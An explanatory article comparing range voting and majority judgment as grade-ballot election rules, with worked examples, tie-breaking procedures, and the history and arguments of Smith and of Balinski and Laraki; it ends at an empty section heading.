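# Range Voting and Majority Judgment: Electing a Candidate by Grades

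## Grade ballots and the other ways of counting votes

Range voting and majority judgment are two rules for electing one candidate. Both use a grade ballot, on which the voter gives each candidate a grade from a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10 or "Bad" to "Excellent", independently of the grades given to the others. Range voting, also called score voting, elects the candidate with the highest total or average grade. Majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median grade, which is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst. Warren D. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, argued for adding up the grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki (2007) proposed majority judgment in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*.

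"Range voting" here means only the totalling rule, but some authors also use the name for the median rule. The political scientist Steven Brams, in *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, labels majority judgment "RV Median". A page on Smith's website, *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, distinguishes the two by calling the averaging rule "ordinary" range voting.

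### Why the method of counting matters

When there are only two candidates, the one with more than half the votes has an obvious claim to win. With three or more, several claims can compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates this with 21 voters who rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
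| 6 | C, B, D, A |

A has the most first places, eight of 21, but the other 13 voters all put A last. C would beat every rival in a two-way contest: A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B loses only to C, and beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. B also has the most votes in total over its three contests, with 44, followed by C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

In the eighteenth century, two French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, began the argument over whether a candidate like B or one like C should win. Borda's reasoning favours B because it is based on the size of the wins and losses, while Condorcet's favours C because C wins every contest. Theorists still disagree about who was right.

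### Ballots that name one candidate or rank them all

Plurality voting, or first past the post, uses the simplest ballot. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In the example, A wins, even though A would lose to each of the other three candidates in a two-way race. The ballot records only a first choice, so the count doesn't reflect that 13 voters like A least.

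Two-round voting, used in French presidential elections, keeps this ballot, but voters may have to use it twice. If nobody wins more than half the votes in the first round, the top two candidates compete in a second. Among the 21 voters, A and B would advance and B would win by 13 to 8.

Instant-runoff voting gets a similar effect from a single ballot on which voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has more than half of the first-place votes, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. The method is also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote, or the Hare rule.

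With three candidates and unchanged opinions, two-round and instant-runoff voting elect the same person, leaving ties aside. With four they can part company, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

Under two-round voting, A and B reach the runoff. D's four supporters then vote for B and C's three vote for A, so A wins by 10 to 9. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first, and C's three ballots transfer to D, who then has seven. B is now last with five and is eliminated next. Those five ballots also transfer to D, so D, who missed the runoff under two-round voting, beats A by 12 to 7.

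The Borda count uses every position in the ranking. With four candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A candidate's Borda score equals the total votes that candidate receives across all their two-way contests, so B's 44 in the first example is also B's Borda score. Here B wins again, with 37 points to C's 30, A's 24 and D's 23.

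Condorcet methods compare candidates two at a time. A candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others is the Condorcet winner, and these methods elect that candidate whenever one exists. C is the Condorcet winner among the 21 voters. Among the 19 there is none: A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 16 to 3, C beats A by 12 to 7, and D loses to both B and C. Majority preferences can thus form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

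Each Condorcet method therefore needs a fallback. Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, so B and C tie here with two wins each. Duncan Black suggested using the Borda count when no Condorcet winner exists, which would elect B in this example.

A ranking records much more than a single name does, but it doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. A voter who writes "B, C" may find the two almost equally good or may regard C as a disaster, and the ballot looks the same. Ranking a long list is also hard work, since voters have to order candidates they have no real opinion about.

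### Ballots that grade

On a grade ballot, the voter grades each candidate independently. Two candidates may receive the same grade, and some grades may go unused. In cumulative voting, by contrast, each voter has a fixed number of points, say ten, to divide among the candidates, so giving a point to one leaves fewer for the rest.

A grade ballot implies a ranking, with ties where grades coincide, but a ranking is not enough to recover the grades. The 21 rankings above therefore do not determine who would win under range voting. A, B or C could win, depending on how far apart the voters place the candidates, but D could not, because every voter puts D below B. Rankings still have an advantage when there are fewer grades than candidates, because grading then forces voters to tie some candidates.

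Approval voting has the shortest possible scale. Voters mark as many candidates as they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

Range voting allows more steps. Smith's original version let voters use any number from −1 to +1. Smith's encyclopedia entry *range voting*, which has the same title as the paper, describes scales of 0 to 9 and 0 to 99, and a variant that lets voters enter an X for "no opinion". Totals and averages always produce the same winner when every voter grades every candidate, but they can produce different winners under this variant, because a little-known candidate with a few enthusiastic grades can have a high average and a low total.

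French researchers in particular have studied range voting with a short scale, such as −1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 2, under the name evaluative voting. In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, Hillinger (2005) groups approval, range and evaluative voting as one family of methods that differ only in the scores they allow.

Majority judgment usually uses words instead of numbers as grades. It elects the candidate with the highest median grade, called the majority-grade. When the number of voters is even, the majority-grade is the lower of the two middle grades. If candidates tie, a procedure called the majority-ranking compares their grades around the median.

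STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff") combines score voting with a runoff. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists. The finalist whom more voters scored above the other then wins, regardless of how far apart they scored the two.

A richer ballot does not make the disagreement between counting rules go away. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4:

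| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Range voting elects A and majority judgment elects B. C is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by three votes to two, and would also win under STAR voting, where A and C are the finalists. The difference between a total and a median is clearest for B. Three voters give B a 3, which fixes B's median at 3 whatever the other two give, so their zeros lower only B's total. C has the highest grade on three of the five ballots, so a majority's favourite can lose under both range voting and majority judgment.

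### Approval voting as the two-grade case

Approval voting is range voting with only the scores 0 and 1, because a candidate's total is the number of voters who approve. Smith represents a range ballot in an election with *c* candidates as a point in a *c*-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is a number between −1 and +1. The approval ballots are the cube's 2<sup>*c*</sup> corners, where every coordinate is either −1 or +1.

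Approval voting is also majority judgment with two grades, as Balinski and Laraki point out. With grades 0 and 1, a candidate's majority-grade is 1 only if more than half the voters approve. Ties are therefore common, and the result usually depends on the tie-break. This removes one majority-grade from each tied candidate and compares the medians of the remaining grades, as often as necessary. Two tied candidates lose the same grade at each step, so the one with more approvals keeps the same lead in ones and has the median of 1 when the medians differ.

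Suppose that 40 of 100 voters approve of A and 30 approve of B. Both start with a majority-grade of 0. The tie-break removes 21 zeros from each candidate, leaving 79 grades each. Ones make up 40 of A's remaining grades, just over half, but only 30 of B's, so A wins, as under approval voting.

With a two-grade ballot, each voter decides how good a candidate must be to be acceptable, and that choice can change the outcome. If the five voters in the table above approve of everyone they grade 3 or higher, B wins with three approvals to two each for A and C. If they approve of everyone they grade 2 or higher, A and C tie with four approvals each and B comes last.

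### Preferences, utilities and grades

A preference is an ordering, in which a voter ranks A above B. A utility is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to a person, so it also captures how much better A would be than B. A grade is an assessment on a scale that the voting rule supplies. Marks on a ballot can express any of the three, and the case for range voting or majority judgment depends heavily on how one interprets them.

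Smith argues that if every voter honestly reported the utility of each candidate's election, adding up the reports would identify the best candidate for society, meaning the one with the largest total utility. But with no limit on the numbers, one dishonest voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility for a favourite. Smith therefore bounds the scale and considers voters who rescale their utilities to fit it, with their best candidate at +1, their worst at −1 and the others proportionally in between.

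Stretching hides how much more the election matters to one voter than to another. A voter for whom three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 would fill in +1, +0.2 and −1, and so would a voter for whom they are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, although the election matters ten times as much to the first voter. Each ballot preserves only the relative gaps within that voter's opinions. Honest stretched ballots are therefore certain to elect the candidate with the highest summed utility only if the gap between best and worst is equally large for everyone.

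Balinski and Laraki write that a grade has "strictly nothing to do with a utility". They give the example of a wine judge, who may dislike a wine but grade it highly for its merits, or enjoy a wine but mark it down for its faults. In their view, a ballot is a message influenced by the voter's wishes, and it may also be influenced by a sense of what is right, the voting rule and how others are likely to vote.

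Either way, the count combines marks from different people, so it matters whether a 4 from one voter means the same as a 4 from another. In an example from Brams, two voters give A a 6 and B a 4, and three give A a 2 and B a 3. A wins on totals, 18 to 17, while B wins on medians, 3 to 2. Now suppose the three are strict markers, whose 2 and 3 mean what the other two would call 3 and 5. On the more generous scale, the totals become 21 for A and 23 for B, so B wins under range voting too.

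Majority judgment happens to elect B both times, but in other cases its winner can change with how leniently a voter grades. In the earlier table of five voters, suppose Voter 1 is lenient, so that this voter's 4, 3 and 1 correspond to everybody else's 2, 1 and 0. Converting Voter 1's grades to the others' scale lowers B's median from 3 to 1, and B loses.

Economists have long doubted that such translations are possible for utilities. Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. His impossibility theorem limits what any rule based on rankings can achieve, but Amartya Sen concluded from it that rankings alone carry too little information and that good social decisions may require comparing welfare between people. Sen was mainly thinking of a planner who judges which policies are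 better for society. Relying on rankings alone is easier to defend when the task is to count votes.

Balinski and Laraki propose a "common language", an ordered scale of grades that all voters understand in the same way. For elections they suggest either the country's school grades or a question with six answers, from "Exceptional" to "Incompetent". Voters then need only use words alike, without comparing their inner satisfactions, much as teachers in one school system roughly agree on what an A is. This seems to demand less than comparable utilities, but whether a whole electorate meets the demand is a question of fact. Balinski and Laraki call the general problem of defining such a language open, and expect different wordings to produce different voting behaviour.

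Adding grades also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal improvements, but a single point often represents a much larger improvement near the top of a scale than in the middle. Denmark's school grades, which Balinski and Laraki cite, ran 0, 3, 5, 6 and so on up to 11 and 13, with numbers left out near both ends so that each point would represent a more equal improvement. A median depends only on the order of the grades, so majority judgment can use words as grades without anyone deciding how far apart they are.

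## How grades become a winner and a ranking

When the grades are words, the winner under range voting can depend on the number assigned to each word. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, describe a jury of six at Université Paris-Dauphine that graded applicants for doctoral fellowships on a five-step scale from "Excellent" to "Insufficient". Student X received one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Student Y received two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. If the five grades are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, X beats Y by 18 to 17. If an Excellent is worth 6 points instead of 4, Y beats X by 21 to 20. The jury used majority judgment, which ranks X ahead of Y regardless of how many points each grade is worth.

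### Choosing a scale

Stretching a numerical scale evenly does not change the ranking under range voting. Whalrus' *RuleRangeVoting*, a documentation page for vote-counting software, gives an example in which one voter grades three candidates 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and another grades them 0, 0.6 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying every grade by ten makes the averages 5, 7 and 6, so the order stays the same. A longer scale does give voters room for finer distinctions.

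The best number of grades depends on who is grading. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki advise using as many grades as people can naturally tell apart. Diving judges use 21, from 0 to 10 in half points, while six or seven seem best for political elections. The numbers on the range voting scale of 0 to 100 have no defined meanings, but a French variant called *vote de valeur* defines each of its five scores, from −2 for "Very hostile" to +2 for "Very favorable".

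School grades are familiar, but their scales differ by country. Dubois (2009), in *On Voting Process and Quantum Mechanics*, lists France's 0 to 20, the American A to F and Germany's 1 to 6, where 1 is the best grade. A ballot that uses such a scale has to make clear which end is best.

In a 2011 poll about the coming French presidential election, the majority judgment ballot asked voters to judge "in conscience" what sort of president each candidate would be. Voters had to tick exactly one of seven answers, from "Outstanding" to "To Reject", for every candidate.

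### One set of ballots, two opposite rankings

Suppose five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Voter 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Range voting needs only the totals. C wins with 16 points, B is second with 15 and A is last with 14.

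For majority judgment, the first step is to sort each candidate's grades from highest to lowest:

| | Highest | 2nd | Middle | 4th | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | **2** | 2 | 2 |

The middle column holds the majority-grades. C's is 2, so C comes last. A and B both have 3, so the majority-ranking removes one 3 from each of them. That leaves A with 4, 3, 3, 1 and B with 5, 5, 2, 0. The lower of the two middle grades is now 3 for A and 2 for B. A therefore wins, and the ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of range voting's.

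B wins under neither rule, despite being the first choice of Voters 1, 2 and 3. Those three voters also make B the Condorcet winner, since B beats both A and C by three votes to two. STAR voting would elect B, because C and B have the highest totals and B wins the runoff between them. This count assumes the ballots are honest, but Voter 3 could have elected B under range voting or majority judgment by raising B's grade from 3 to 5.

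A beats B because A's grades lie closer together. Balinski and Laraki's 2017 paper explains the tie-break as a comparison of pairs of grades, working outwards from the middle. The pair on either side of the median is 3 and 3 for A, and 5 and 2 for B. A candidate wins if their pair is at least as good at both ends and better at one. Neither pair meets that test here, because B's pair has both the highest grade and the lowest. The narrower pair then wins, on the ground that it shows more agreement among the voters.

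The same preference for agreement is one reason for choosing the lower middle grade. Balinski and Laraki give the example of two judges who award one competitor 10.9 and 9.8 and another 10.5 and 10.2. The lower middle grades are 9.8 and 10.2, so the competitor on whom the judges agree more closely ranks higher. Using the upper middle grades, 10.9 and 10.5, would reverse the order. Their other reason is that a high grade should require the support of an absolute majority, and half the voters is not a majority.

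This convention decides the contest between A and B. Using the upper middle grade instead would leave A with 3 and B with 5 after the first removal, and B would win. Dubois, who calls majority judgment "range voting", gets this detail wrong by removing the grade at position *n*/2 in a list ordered from best to worst, where *n* is the number of grades. When *n* is even, that is the upper middle grade.

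Range voting adds up all of a candidate's grades, and majority judgment can be seen as dropping the extreme ones first. Diving competitions with five judges also do this, discarding each dive's highest and lowest marks. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, describes majority judgment as this kind of trimming taken as far as it can go while still producing a result. In the example, C wins if all five grades count. Dropping each candidate's highest and lowest grade leaves A with 9 points, B with 10 and C with 9, so B wins. Dropping two from each end leaves only the medians, and A wins on the tie-break.

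### The majority-value

A candidate's majority-value is the list of their grades in the order they would be removed, round by round. Its first entry is the majority-grade, its second is the majority-grade of what remains after removing the first, and so on until no grades are left.

Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be a candidate's highest grade, *r*<sub>2</sub> the next highest and so on. With five voters, the majority-value is

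(*r*<sub>3</sub>, *r*<sub>4</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>5</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>).

It starts in the middle and then alternates between the next grade down and the next grade up. With an even number of voters, it starts at the lower middle grade and goes up first. For six voters, the list is

(*r*<sub>4</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub>, *r*<sub>5</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>6</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>).

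In the example, the majority-values are:

| | Majority-value |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 1, 4 |
| B | 3, 2, 5, 0, 5 |
| C | 2, 2, 5, 2, 5 |

When two candidates' lists are compared from left to right, the candidate with the higher grade at the first difference ranks higher. A beats B at the second entry, so B's 5 in third place has no effect. Because every grade here is a single digit, the lists can also be written as the decimals 3.3314, 3.2505 and 2.2525, and the largest number wins. Balinski and Laraki do the same with Danish school grades, using two digits for each grade after the first, so grades of 11, 10, 9, 7 and 7 become 9.07100711.

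Two candidates tie under the full majority judgment procedure only if they have the same set of grades. This happened to two other students graded by the Paris-Dauphine jury, who each received one Very Good, four Goods and one Passable. Candidates with the same grades also have the same total, so they tie under range voting too. Range voting can also tie candidates with different grades, if those grades add up to the same total. It therefore needs a separate tie-break, though this will rarely matter in a large electorate.

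The procedure can separate more than two candidates at once. Balinski and Laraki apply it to the marks that nine judges gave at a 2001 figure skating championship in Salt Lake City, which used a different rule. Three skaters, Savoie, Honda and Weiss, have a majority-grade of 10.8. Their second majority-grades are 10.8, 10.7 and 10.6, so they rank in that order. Ranked by average marks, Savoie is still first of the three, but Weiss is ahead of Honda by 10.73 to 10.72.

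### Blank grades

Both counts are straightforward as long as every voter grades every candidate. Once voters may leave blanks, the rules need an extra instruction, and it can decide the election. Suppose Voter 5 in the example has no opinion of B and leaves the space empty instead of writing 0:

| Rule | Treatment of the blank | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, total | Adds nothing | C, with 16 to B's 15 |
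| Range voting, average | Left out | B, with 3.75 to C's 3.2 |
| Majority judgment | Lowest grade | A, as before |
| Majority judgment | Left out | B |

B's average rises because the 15 points now come from four voters instead of five. On a scale starting at 0, a blank affects the total as the lowest grade would. On a scale from −1 to +1, such as Smith's original one, it has the same effect as the middle grade. If the rule uses totals, a blank therefore hurts a candidate much more on the first scale than on the second. Averages avoid this difference but can favour little-known candidates.

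The Whalrus software leaves blanks out of the average unless the user chooses otherwise. In its example, one candidate receives 8 and 6 on a ten-point scale, for an average of 7. Another receives a 10 and a blank, for an average of 10 if the blank is ignored or 5 if it counts as 0. The user can also count blanks as 0 but ignore missing grades for candidates who weren't yet available when the voter voted. A candidate with no grades gets 0 or another default that the user has set.

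Leaving blanks out is more awkward under majority judgment, because the candidates' lists then have different lengths. In the last row of the table, B's remaining grades are 5, 5, 3 and 2, which still give a majority-grade of 3. Removing the 3 leaves 5, 5 and 2, so B's second majority-grade is 5 and B passes A. But the majority-ranking is defined only for candidates with the same number of grades, and here B has four while A has five.

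Balinski and Laraki's ballot avoids the problem by requiring voters to grade every candidate. If a voter skips a candidate, the organisers can reject the ballot or fill the gap with the lowest grade. *Legislatures Elected by Evaluative Proportional Representation (EPR)*, which describes a related method for filling a whole legislature, counts every ungraded candidate as a "Reject". This gives every candidate the same number of grades, but it treats not knowing a candidate as the worst possible judgment. It therefore favours well-known candidates, as adding up grades does on a scale that starts at 0.

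### A shortcut for large electorates

With thousands of voters and only six or seven grades, many candidates will share a majority-grade, and removing grades one at a time would be slow. The majority-gauge is a shortcut that needs each candidate's majority-grade, the share of voters who graded the candidate above it, and the share who graded the candidate below it.

Balinski and Laraki illustrate it with a poll that the firm OpinionWay carried out just before the 2012 French presidential election. They used 737 of its 993 ballots, selected so that the first-choice votes closely matched the official result. The socialist François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good:

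| | Above Good | Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 45.05% | 11.67% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 25.24% | 40.71% |

For each candidate, one group of voters gave a grade above the majority-grade and another gave a grade below it. The largest of these four groups decides the order. If it gave the higher grade, the candidate it was grading ranks above the other, and if it gave the lower grade, that candidate ranks below. Here the largest group is the 45.05% who graded Hollande above Good, so Hollande wins.

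The shortcut works because a large group of dissenters reaches close to the middle of a candidate's sorted grades. Laraki describes the rule as finding the candidate whose median grades run out soonest as you move outwards from the middle. The full procedure also moves outwards, one grade at a time. For Hollande and Bayrou, the first 74 entries of both majority-values are Good. The 75th is Very Good for Hollande and Good for Bayrou, so Hollande ranks higher, as he does under the shortcut.

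To rank a whole field of candidates, one can add a plus or minus to each majority-grade. A candidate gets a plus if more voters graded them above the majority-grade than below it, and a minus otherwise. Hollande's gauge is then written (45.05%, Good+, 43.28%). Among candidates with the same majority-grade, those with a plus come first, starting with the largest share of voters above the grade. Those with a minus follow, starting with the smallest share below it.

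Whenever the gauge separates two candidates, it agrees with the majority-ranking. It can fail to separate them if two of the four groups tie for largest, as happens in the five-voter example. One voter grades A above A's majority-grade and one below it, while two grade B above B's majority-grade and two below it. B's two groups tie for largest, and one favors B while the other counts against B, so only the full procedure can rank the two candidates. Such ties become very unlikely as the electorate grows. Balinski and Laraki report that the gauge had been enough in every use of majority judgment up to that point with about 20 or more voters and about six grades.

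### Other ways to separate equal medians

*Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (Fabre, 2020) compares Balinski and Laraki's tie-break with several other ways to rank candidates who share the highest median. Let *p* be the share of voters who grade a candidate above the median, *q* the share who grade the candidate below it, and *m* the share who give the median grade. Majority judgment breaks the tie by the largest *p* or *q* among the tied candidates. Fabre's "typical judgment" ranks them by *p* − *q*, the "usual judgment" by (*p* − *q*)/*m*, and the "central judgment" by the size of *p* relative to *q*.

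None of these rules would change the winner of the 2012 poll, but they disagree further down. Five candidates had a majority-grade of Poor, listed here in the order that majority judgment gives them:

| | *p* | *m* | *q* | Typical: *p* − *q* | Usual: (*p* − *q*)/*m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont-Aignan | 40.57% | 25.51% | 33.92% | +6.65 | +0.26 |
| Joly | 36.77% | 24.69% | 38.53% | −1.76 | −0.07 |
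| Poutou | 26.19% | 28.09% | 45.73% | −19.54 | −0.70 |
| Le Pen | 46.13% | 6.24% | 47.63% | −1.50 | −0.24 |
| Arthaud | 24.83% | 25.24% | 49.93% | −25.10 | −0.99 |

The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen is fourth in this group under majority judgment, third under the usual judgment and second under the typical and central judgments. Few voters graded her Poor, and the rest divided almost evenly between higher and lower grades. Majority judgment uses only the larger share, the 47.63% who graded her below Poor. The typical judgment uses the difference between the two shares, which is small. The usual judgment divides that difference by her very small share of Poor grades, which makes it count for more. The central judgment uses the ratio of *p* to *q*, which is slightly higher for her than for Joly.

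Fabre mainly objects that majority judgment's tie-break is not continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the shares can greatly change a candidate's standing. For example, in the poll of 737 voters, 332 graded Hollande above Good and 319 graded him below. If seven of those 332 had graded him below Good instead, the counts would be 325 and 326. The largest group would then be the voters who wanted a lower grade for Hollande, and Bayrou would win, even though far more voters graded Bayrou below Good than above it, 300 to 251. Under the typical or usual judgment, Hollande would still win comfortably after the switch.

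The usual judgment avoids such jumps even when a candidate's median changes. Its score runs from −1, when half the voters grade the candidate below the majority-grade, to +1, when half grade the candidate above it. A candidate at +1 is about to move up to the next grade and would enter it at −1, so +1 on one grade and −1 on the next are the same position.

Balinski and Laraki have theorems that single out their tie-break, but Fabre argues that the main one holds only for continuous scales, not for the short lists of grades that real ballots use. Majority judgment still has a practical advantage in small groups because it separates any two candidates whose grades differ at all. In the five-voter example, *p* equals *q* for both A and B, so the typical, usual and central judgments all leave them tied.

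## What Smith, Balinski and Laraki, and Rivest and Smith proposed

Smith argued for range voting in December 2000, and Balinski and Laraki published majority judgment in May 2007. Adding up scores and taking medians were both old ideas by then. A third paper, by Smith and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, appeared in August 2007 and deals with the separate problem of how voters can check a count without revealing how they voted.

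### Scores and medians before 2000

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined voters who have a score in mind for each candidate, between 0 and a maximum *R*. Balinski and Laraki, who regard him as a forerunner, explain that he used this idea to justify the Borda count. His voters submit only a ranking, so Laplace calculated the average score for each place in the ranking. With three candidates, and scores equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the lowest averages *R*/4, the middle one *R*/2 and the highest 3*R*/4. These averages are equally spaced, as are the points in the Borda count.

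The statistician Francis Galton arrived at the median by considering how a jury should set damages, or a committee decide on a grant, when each member has a different amount in mind and all should have equal authority. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes his 1907 letter to *Nature* on the problem, "One Vote, One Value". If five members propose £100, £120, £150, £200 and £1,000, the average is £314, which four of them think too high. The median is £150, and a majority would find any other amount too high or too low. The biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

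In 1899, Galton suggested a way to estimate the median by a show of hands. The chair names two sums of money and counts how many people want less than the lower sum, more than the higher one, or something in between. If opinions follow a bell curve, these three counts are enough to locate the median. Balinski and Laraki credit Galton with the key idea behind their method, but they reject his advice to average the two middle values when the number of voters is even. In 2007 they announced a book called *One-Value, One-Vote*, a reversal of Galton's title "One Vote, One Value".

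Galton's examples involve amounts, but the mathematician D. M. Y. Sommerville soon applied the method to people. *A Problem in Voting* (Sommerville, 1910) orders candidates by their middle position in the electors' rankings and names Galton as the source. A candidate's middle rank still depends on who else is standing, but a grade doesn't have to. According to Balinski and Laraki, figure skating also used median ranks until 2004, with improvised rules for ties.

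Sports judges were adding up scores long before Smith's paper too. Smith notes that Mike Ossipoff, who kept a web page on voting methods, called range voting the "Olympic 0-10 system" because skating and gymnastics judges used it. Smith traces the idea of judging elections by the voters' summed utility at least partly to the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, and cites a 1983 study in which Robert Bordley used it to compare voting methods by simulation. Smith lists his main contributions as a theory of how voters behave in large elections and a much bigger simulation that included range voting.

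### Smith's case for adding scores

Smith wrote the paper while working at NEC's research institute in Princeton, a month after the disputed presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Its footnotes mention Florida several times. Ralph Nader received 97,488 votes there, and Bush's lead over Gore was less than 1% of that number. The *New York Times* had urged Nader's supporters to vote for Gore. Smith considered this sound tactical advice under plurality voting and a good reason to replace that system, because he thought voters should be able to give their favourite full support without wasting their vote.

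Smith writes a vote as a list of numbers, such as (+1, −1, +0.3, −0.9, +1) in a five-candidate election. Plurality, approval voting and the Borda count also add up such lists, and differ only in which lists they allow. A plurality voter must give one candidate a 1 and the rest 0, and a Borda voter must use each of a fixed set of numbers once. A theorem of Smith's singles out range voting among these methods.

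Adding scores is also easy to administer. With 12 candidates, each polling station reports only 12 totals. An instant-runoff count may require the station to report how many voters chose each of about 480 million possible rankings, or to send in every ballot. Majority judgment is nearly as easy as range voting, since a station reports only how many of each grade every candidate received.

Smith expected most tactical voters to use only the two ends of the scale, which would turn range voting into approval voting. He still wanted the numbers in between, and borrowed an example from the mathematician Donald Saari to explain why. Of 1,000 voters, 999 think A slightly better than B and both far better than C. The remaining voter prefers C, then B, then A. If everyone approves of their top two, B wins by 1,000 to 999, although almost everyone prefers A. On a range ballot from 0 to 1, A wins if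 just a dozen of the 999 honestly give B 0.9 instead of 1. Smith guessed that about 10% of voters would be this honest, but gave no evidence.

The longer scale also helps with candidates whom voters have never heard of. Smith expected approval voters to reject them as a precaution. He recommended letting range voters grade the candidates they know and then write "give each of the remaining candidates X", where X is a number they choose.

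His main objection to rankings is that they leave out information needed to identify the best winner. Here is his example of two small electorates, with the utility that each voter would get from each candidate:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate 1, first voter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Electorate 1, second voter | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **3** |
| Electorate 2, first voter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
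| Electorate 2, second voter | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **3** | **4** |

In both electorates, the first voter ranks the candidates C, B, A and the second ranks them B, C, A. A rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result both times. By Smith's standard, B is the better winner in the first electorate and C in the second.

### Balinski and Laraki's case for judging merit

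Balinski and Laraki also blame the ranking ballot for the impossibility theorems of voting theory, but their complaint is that theorists had long treated a ranking as both the message a voter sends and a complete description of what the voter wants. A voter who writes "A, B, C" might want exactly that final order, might care only that A wins, or might have chosen the order for tactical reasons.

They add that rankings can't satisfactorily determine both a winner and a final order. Suppose 999 judges split evenly between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. One more judge ranks the candidates A, C, B. The first 999 rankings cancel out, so it seems fair for the last judge to decide the winner. The Borda count elects A, with 1,001 points to C's 1,000 and B's 999. But its full ranking is A, C, B, which only one of the 1,000 judges chose.

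Condorcet also proposed choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments on the ballots. Here, the rankings A > B > C and C > A > B tie. Balinski and Laraki find this reasonable as a ranking of the candidates, but they don't find it reasonable to make A and C joint winners. They prove that no method based on rankings can meet a few modest conditions for both choosing a winner and ranking the candidates. The conflict disappears when each candidate receives a final grade, because the grades then determine the order.

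Balinski and Laraki took the idea of grading from juries. Judges of skating, wine and piano playing had used grades for years, and Balinski and Laraki saw an election as a similar task. They tried their method on a wine competition in 2006, before they published it. Their 2007 paper ends with a passage from Ramon Lull, who in 1299 wanted electors to swear on the gospels that they would choose the person with the best character, knowledge and "disposition of the heart".

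A judge may want to be honest, to agree with colleagues or to help a friend, and those running the contest can't know which. Balinski and Laraki therefore designed their method without assuming any particular utility for the judges. Smith instead began with the utilities he wanted the election to maximize.

### What they agree on and where they conflict

Despite their different starting points, Smith wants much the same ballot as Balinski and Laraki, with grades instead of rankings. Both sides regard approval voting as a step in the right direction that offers too few grades. They seem to have reached these views separately, and the 2007 paper doesn't cite Smith.

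Smith wants to add the grades, but Balinski and Laraki say that "adding grades is meaningless". They do allow one kind of adding in their theory. If the distance between a judge's own grade and the final grade measures the judge's discontent, the median minimizes total discontent. But this is discontent with the grade, whereas Smith's sum measures how well off people are once the winner takes office.

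The two sides also differ on why people vote. Smith calculates that if a million voters lean 51 to 49 towards one of two candidates, the chance that a single vote changes the result is about 10<sup>−90</sup>. He concludes that voting is usually irrational for anyone who cares only about the outcome, and that it should at least be quick and cheap. Balinski and Laraki also note that voters hardly expect to decide an election, but conclude that people vote because they feel a moral duty to express themselves. They cite the many people who cast blank ballots, and hope that a richer set of grades will encourage more people to vote.

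Both views have a weak point. Smith needs ballots to carry information about utilities, yet he expects most voters to exaggerate. Balinski and Laraki's comparison with juries is strongest for wine judges, who have little personal stake in which bottle gets a medal. Balinski and Laraki accept that voters' own wishes can influence a ballot, and these wishes are likely to matter much more in an election because voters have to live under the winner.

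### Rivest and Smith's ballots that voters can check

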